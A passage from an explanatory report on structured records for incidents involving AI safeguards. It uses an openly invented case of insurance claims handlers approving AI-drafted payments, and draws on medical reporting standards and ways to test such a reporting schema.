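| Model version | The supplier's claims model 4.1, then 4.2 from 6 April; default settings |
| Exposure | 4,000 claims |
| Comparison | Another 4,000 claims from the same weeks, which software chose at random and paid without approval |
| Activations | Of 400 wrong drafts, handlers stopped 96 and missed 284. They refused another 20, but managers overrode them. Handlers also refused 60 correct drafts. |
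| Intermediate steps | Handlers opened the documents for 760 of 800 claims in quiet hours and 200 of 3,200 in busy hours. They had opened them before 108 of their 116 refusals of wrong drafts. |
| Context | Eight handlers, with at least five minutes per claim in quiet hours and less than one in busy hours. Handlers can refuse a draft, but managers can overrule them. No sign of organised fraud. |
| Outcome and detection | Auditors re-examined all 8,000 claims without knowing which group each came from. They found 304 wrong payments with approval (16 in quiet hours, 288 in busy hours) and 400 without it (80 and 320). |
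| Near misses and quiet periods | The 96 wrong drafts that handlers stopped. There were no refusals on 3 April, a public holiday with 12 claims. Handlers refused 12 of 40 extra claims that contained planted errors. |
| Changes during the period | The model update on 6 April, in both groups |
| Rival explanations | Newer handlers work more of the busy hours. Errors in busy-hour claims may be harder to spot. |
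| Reporter's stake | The claims department proposed the approval step and wrote this record. The auditors work for an outside firm. |

The risk ratio is 304 ÷ 400 = 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.88, so approval prevented about a quarter of the wrong payments. In quiet hours the ratio is 0.20 (0.12 to 0.34), and in busy hours it is 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05). Overall, 7.6% of the claims with approval ended in a wrong payment. This matches the transport formula's prediction for this insurer by design, since both sets of numbers are invented.

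The record also supports a claim about how approval worked. Handlers stopped 96 wrong drafts, and there were 96 fewer wrong payments than in the comparison group, so their refusals can account for the whole effect. Real figures would rarely match exactly, because chance alone could move the difference between the groups by about 50 in either direction. But a large gap between the two figures would be informative. If there had been only 20 fewer wrong payments, something else would probably have caught most of the 96 errors anyway. If there had been 200 fewer, approval must have prevented errors that the activation counts leave out, perhaps because handlers corrected drafts without formally refusing them.

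The evidence that handlers missed errors for lack of time is weaker. They rarely opened documents in busy hours and missed most of the errors, as the insurer had predicted in February. But newer handlers work more of those hours, and they might open fewer documents however much time they had. The insurer could test whether time matters by giving fewer claims to some busy-hour handlers, chosen at random.

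### What three missing fields would cost

Deleting a field from the record shows what it contributes:

| Deleted field | Conclusion that falls | What readers still know |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, including the outcomes in that group | Approval prevented about a quarter of the wrong payments | Handlers stopped 96 of 400 wrong drafts |
| Intermediate steps | Handlers missed errors in busy hours because they didn't open the documents | Approval did much less in busy hours than in quiet ones |
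| Context, including the split between quiet and busy hours | An office with five minutes per claim should expect far better results | Approval prevented about a quarter of the wrong payments on average |

Without the comparison, readers can't tell whether the 96 errors would have turned into wrong payments. A later check might have caught them, as nurses at the invented hospital caught some of the doses that pharmacists missed.

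Without a record of the intermediate steps, the insurer wouldn't know what to fix. If handlers don't open the documents, the insurer needs more handlers or fewer claims. If they open the documents but misread them, a screen that shows the claimed amount next to the receipt might work better and cost less.

The missing context would matter most to other organisations. Suppose a second insurer has the same error rate but gives its handlers five minutes for every claim. It would expect about 2% wrong payments if it had the full record, but 7.6% if it had only the average, and it might then decide that approval isn't worth the staff time.

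### Reporting standards in medicine

Medical researchers have had similar trouble with incomplete reports. In a 2013 study, Hoffmann, Erueti and Glasziou found that published trials adequately described only 39% of 137 non-drug treatments, such as exercise programmes. After they wrote to the researchers who had run the trials, the figure rose to 59%, so asking later recovers only some of the missing details.

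In *Better reporting of interventions* (2014), Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues later published TIDieR, a 12-item checklist for describing a treatment well enough for someone else to repeat it. One item is the reason for expecting the treatment to work, which is the source of the "expected mechanism" field. Two other items cover how researchers planned to make sure that people followed the treatment and how far people actually did. By this standard, the insurer's report should give both the rule that handlers check every draft and the share of claims for which they opened the documents, which was only 24%.

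A 2018 extension, TIDieR-PHP, covers public health programmes and policies. These are more like a company-wide approval rule than a course of physiotherapy is. The 2025 edition of CONSORT, the main reporting standard for randomised trials, also draws on TIDieR.

DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) is closer to the subject. It covers small, early studies of AI systems that advise clinicians on real patients, and has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Reports should include the system's version, any changes to it during the study, how often users agreed with its advice, why they departed from it, and which errors occurred. For a safeguard, the agreement rate is hard to interpret by itself. If a pharmacist approves 99% of an AI system's drafts, the pharmacist may be inattentive or the system may be very good, and only a separate count of wrong drafts can show which.

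DECIDE-AI treats the AI system as the thing under study, so a report on a safeguard has to describe the safeguard separately. Related guidelines include CONSORT-AI (2020) for randomised trials and CHART (2025) for studies of chatbots that give health advice.

CARE (Gagnier, Kienle and colleagues, 2013) is for reports on single patients. Its 13 items include a timeline, the other diagnoses the doctor considered, and the patient's view of the treatment. The other diagnoses correspond to rival explanations. The patient's view suggests asking the people who operate the safeguard, something the fifteen fields could easily miss. A claims handler might mention that refusing a draft takes eleven clicks and approving it takes one. Their answers fit best under intermediate steps.

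A longer guide to CARE followed in 2017. Surgeons have their own version, SCARE, and its developers revised it in 2025 to cover the use of AI.

All three standards are for people publishing a study or a notable case. A bank where nothing happened in March has neither to publish, so the field for near misses and quiet periods draws more on aviation and drug safety than on these checklists.

### A short core and a restricted extension

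The insurer's record is about as long as a public report should be. Its entries are mostly numbers, dates and short descriptions, and none identifies a customer. This would be the core record, and the evidence behind it would go into an extended record that only approved investigators could read.

| Subject | Core record | Extended record |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Model version, link to public documentation | Full change log, code around the model, access for re-running the incident |
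| Safeguard's activity | Four activation counts | Complete logs with timestamps, including the text that triggered each activation |
| People | Number of reviewers, time per case, authority | Interviews, individual reviewers' records |
| Attackers | Rough level of skill and persistence | The wording or method that got through |
| Agent's tools | Names, versions and what they allow | What the agent tried to do with each tool, and the errors it met |

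The division follows Ezell and colleagues in several respects. They want incident reports to include the exact model and system version, basic facts about the agent's tools, and redacted logs where possible. Developers would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. Ezell and colleagues also suggest keeping logs longer where an agent makes financial decisions or can spend a user's money, even if nobody has reported an incident. Keeping logs longer would also help in studying safeguards, because investigators could examine months in which a safeguard seemed to be working.

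A small clinic may be unable to fill in even the core. Sidhu and colleagues propose that a first report need only include what the reporter can reasonably provide, and that later reports carry the same identification number so readers can link them. The clinic could first report the safeguard, its workload and the number of orders, write "unknown" for the number of missed errors, and add that figure if it later audits a sample.

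Restricting access prevents outsiders from checking the public numbers against the logs. The body that holds the extended records could check for them, for example by comparing a random 5% of core records with the evidence behind them each year and publishing how often each field was wrong. If the recorded time per case was too high in a third of the records checked, researchers would know to distrust that field.

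### Free text and fixed categories

A computer can easily count answers to "could reviewers refuse a draft?" if the choices are yes, no and unknown. Free text is harder to compare, but it can hold facts that nobody thought to ask about. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes involving the same driverless vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A form that records only the type of harm and a broad technical cause could put both crashes in the same category, and engineers would then have no reason to look for two different faults.

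Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Someone can sort an incident again under new categories only if the report includes the original description as well as the category.

The record should use a fixed set of answers for facts that researchers will want to count, such as whether the safeguard was on, and a short free-text account of the order of events. Language models can do much of the later sorting, provided that people check a sample.

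Fixed questions can be unclear too. The European Commission's forms ask for an incident's end date, but Sidhu and colleagues observe that this could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. If a bank repaired its assistant in May but customers kept losing money until July, two careful reporters could give dates two months apart.

Reporters also need to show how sure they are of each entry, which Sidhu and colleagues want them to mark as known, estimated or unknown. The insurer's count of 4,000 claims is known, while a chatbot provider that uses writing style to work out how many attackers it had should mark that number as estimated.

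A report should label causes separately. The AI Incident Database uses a taxonomy by Pittaras and McGregor that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". For safeguards, a cause should count as known only if a comparison or a trace from inside the case rules out the other serious explanations. In the insurer's record, refusals are a known cause of the fall in wrong payments. Lack of time is only a potential cause of the missed errors, because the handlers' experience could also explain them.

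Two labels are crude, since a cause labeled "possible" may be nearly certain or a mere guess. A longer scale would capture more, but raters might disagree more about where each case belongs. A simpler solution is to keep the two labels and require one sentence of evidence beside each, so that readers can apply a stricter standard.

### Testing the schema

A schema (a fixed set of fields and rules for filling them in) may look sensible without helping anyone reach the right conclusion. Researchers can test whether independent teams find the same mechanism in the same records.

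Suppose two teams read 40 records of approval steps that let errors through. For each one, they decide whether reviewers mostly didn't look, looked but didn't notice, or noticed but couldn't stop the error. If the teams agree on 30 records and would have agreed on 12 by luck, then kappa, which corrects for such luck, is

(30 − 12) ÷ (40 − 12) = 0.64

Two other teams should read ordinary reports on the same 40 deployments. If they agree with each other as well as the teams using the new fields, the fields do not improve agreement. Naranjo's scale for drug reactions passed a test of this kind, although later raters sometimes agreed less.

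Teams might agree only because they all copied the reporter's explanation. To check for this, researchers could hide the entries for expected mechanism and rival explanations from half of the teams. They also should not count several copies of one language model as independent teams, because the copies are likely to share the same mistakes.

Teams can honestly agree and still be wrong, so some records should come from deployments where the researchers know the answer. They could set up approval steps in a controlled exercise, secretly give some reviewers too little time and deny others the power to refuse, and write a record for each. Other teams would then see only the records, with the entries for time and authority hidden so that they couldn't simply read off the answer. A good schema should still let them work out which reviewers had which problem.

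A harder test of the records is to use them to predict the safeguard's effect at a site that researchers have held back. The team making the prediction would read the records from the other sites and the held-back site's context, but not its activations, intermediate steps or outcome.

The five invented sites from the meta-analysis show how to score this. An analyst removes one site at a time and predicts its risk ratio from the other four. If the analyst uses the average of all four, the predictions are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.2. If the analyst uses only the sites where reviewers had the same amount of time, the factor falls to about 1.4. (These are averages on the log scale, and a perfect prediction would have a factor of 1.)

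This improvement is overstated because the analyst already knew that time separated the good results from the bad ones at these five sites. A fair test needs new sites and predictions made in advance. If predictions based on the records beat the simple average at 15 of 20 new sites, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since 20 coin tosses give 15 or more heads only about 2% of the time.

Researchers can use the same test to shorten the form. They would delete one field at a time, have new teams make the predictions again, and see whether the errors grow. If deleting a field such as the model's settings affects neither the predictions nor the teams' ability to identify the mechanism, researchers should leave it out, because organisations are more likely to complete a shorter form.
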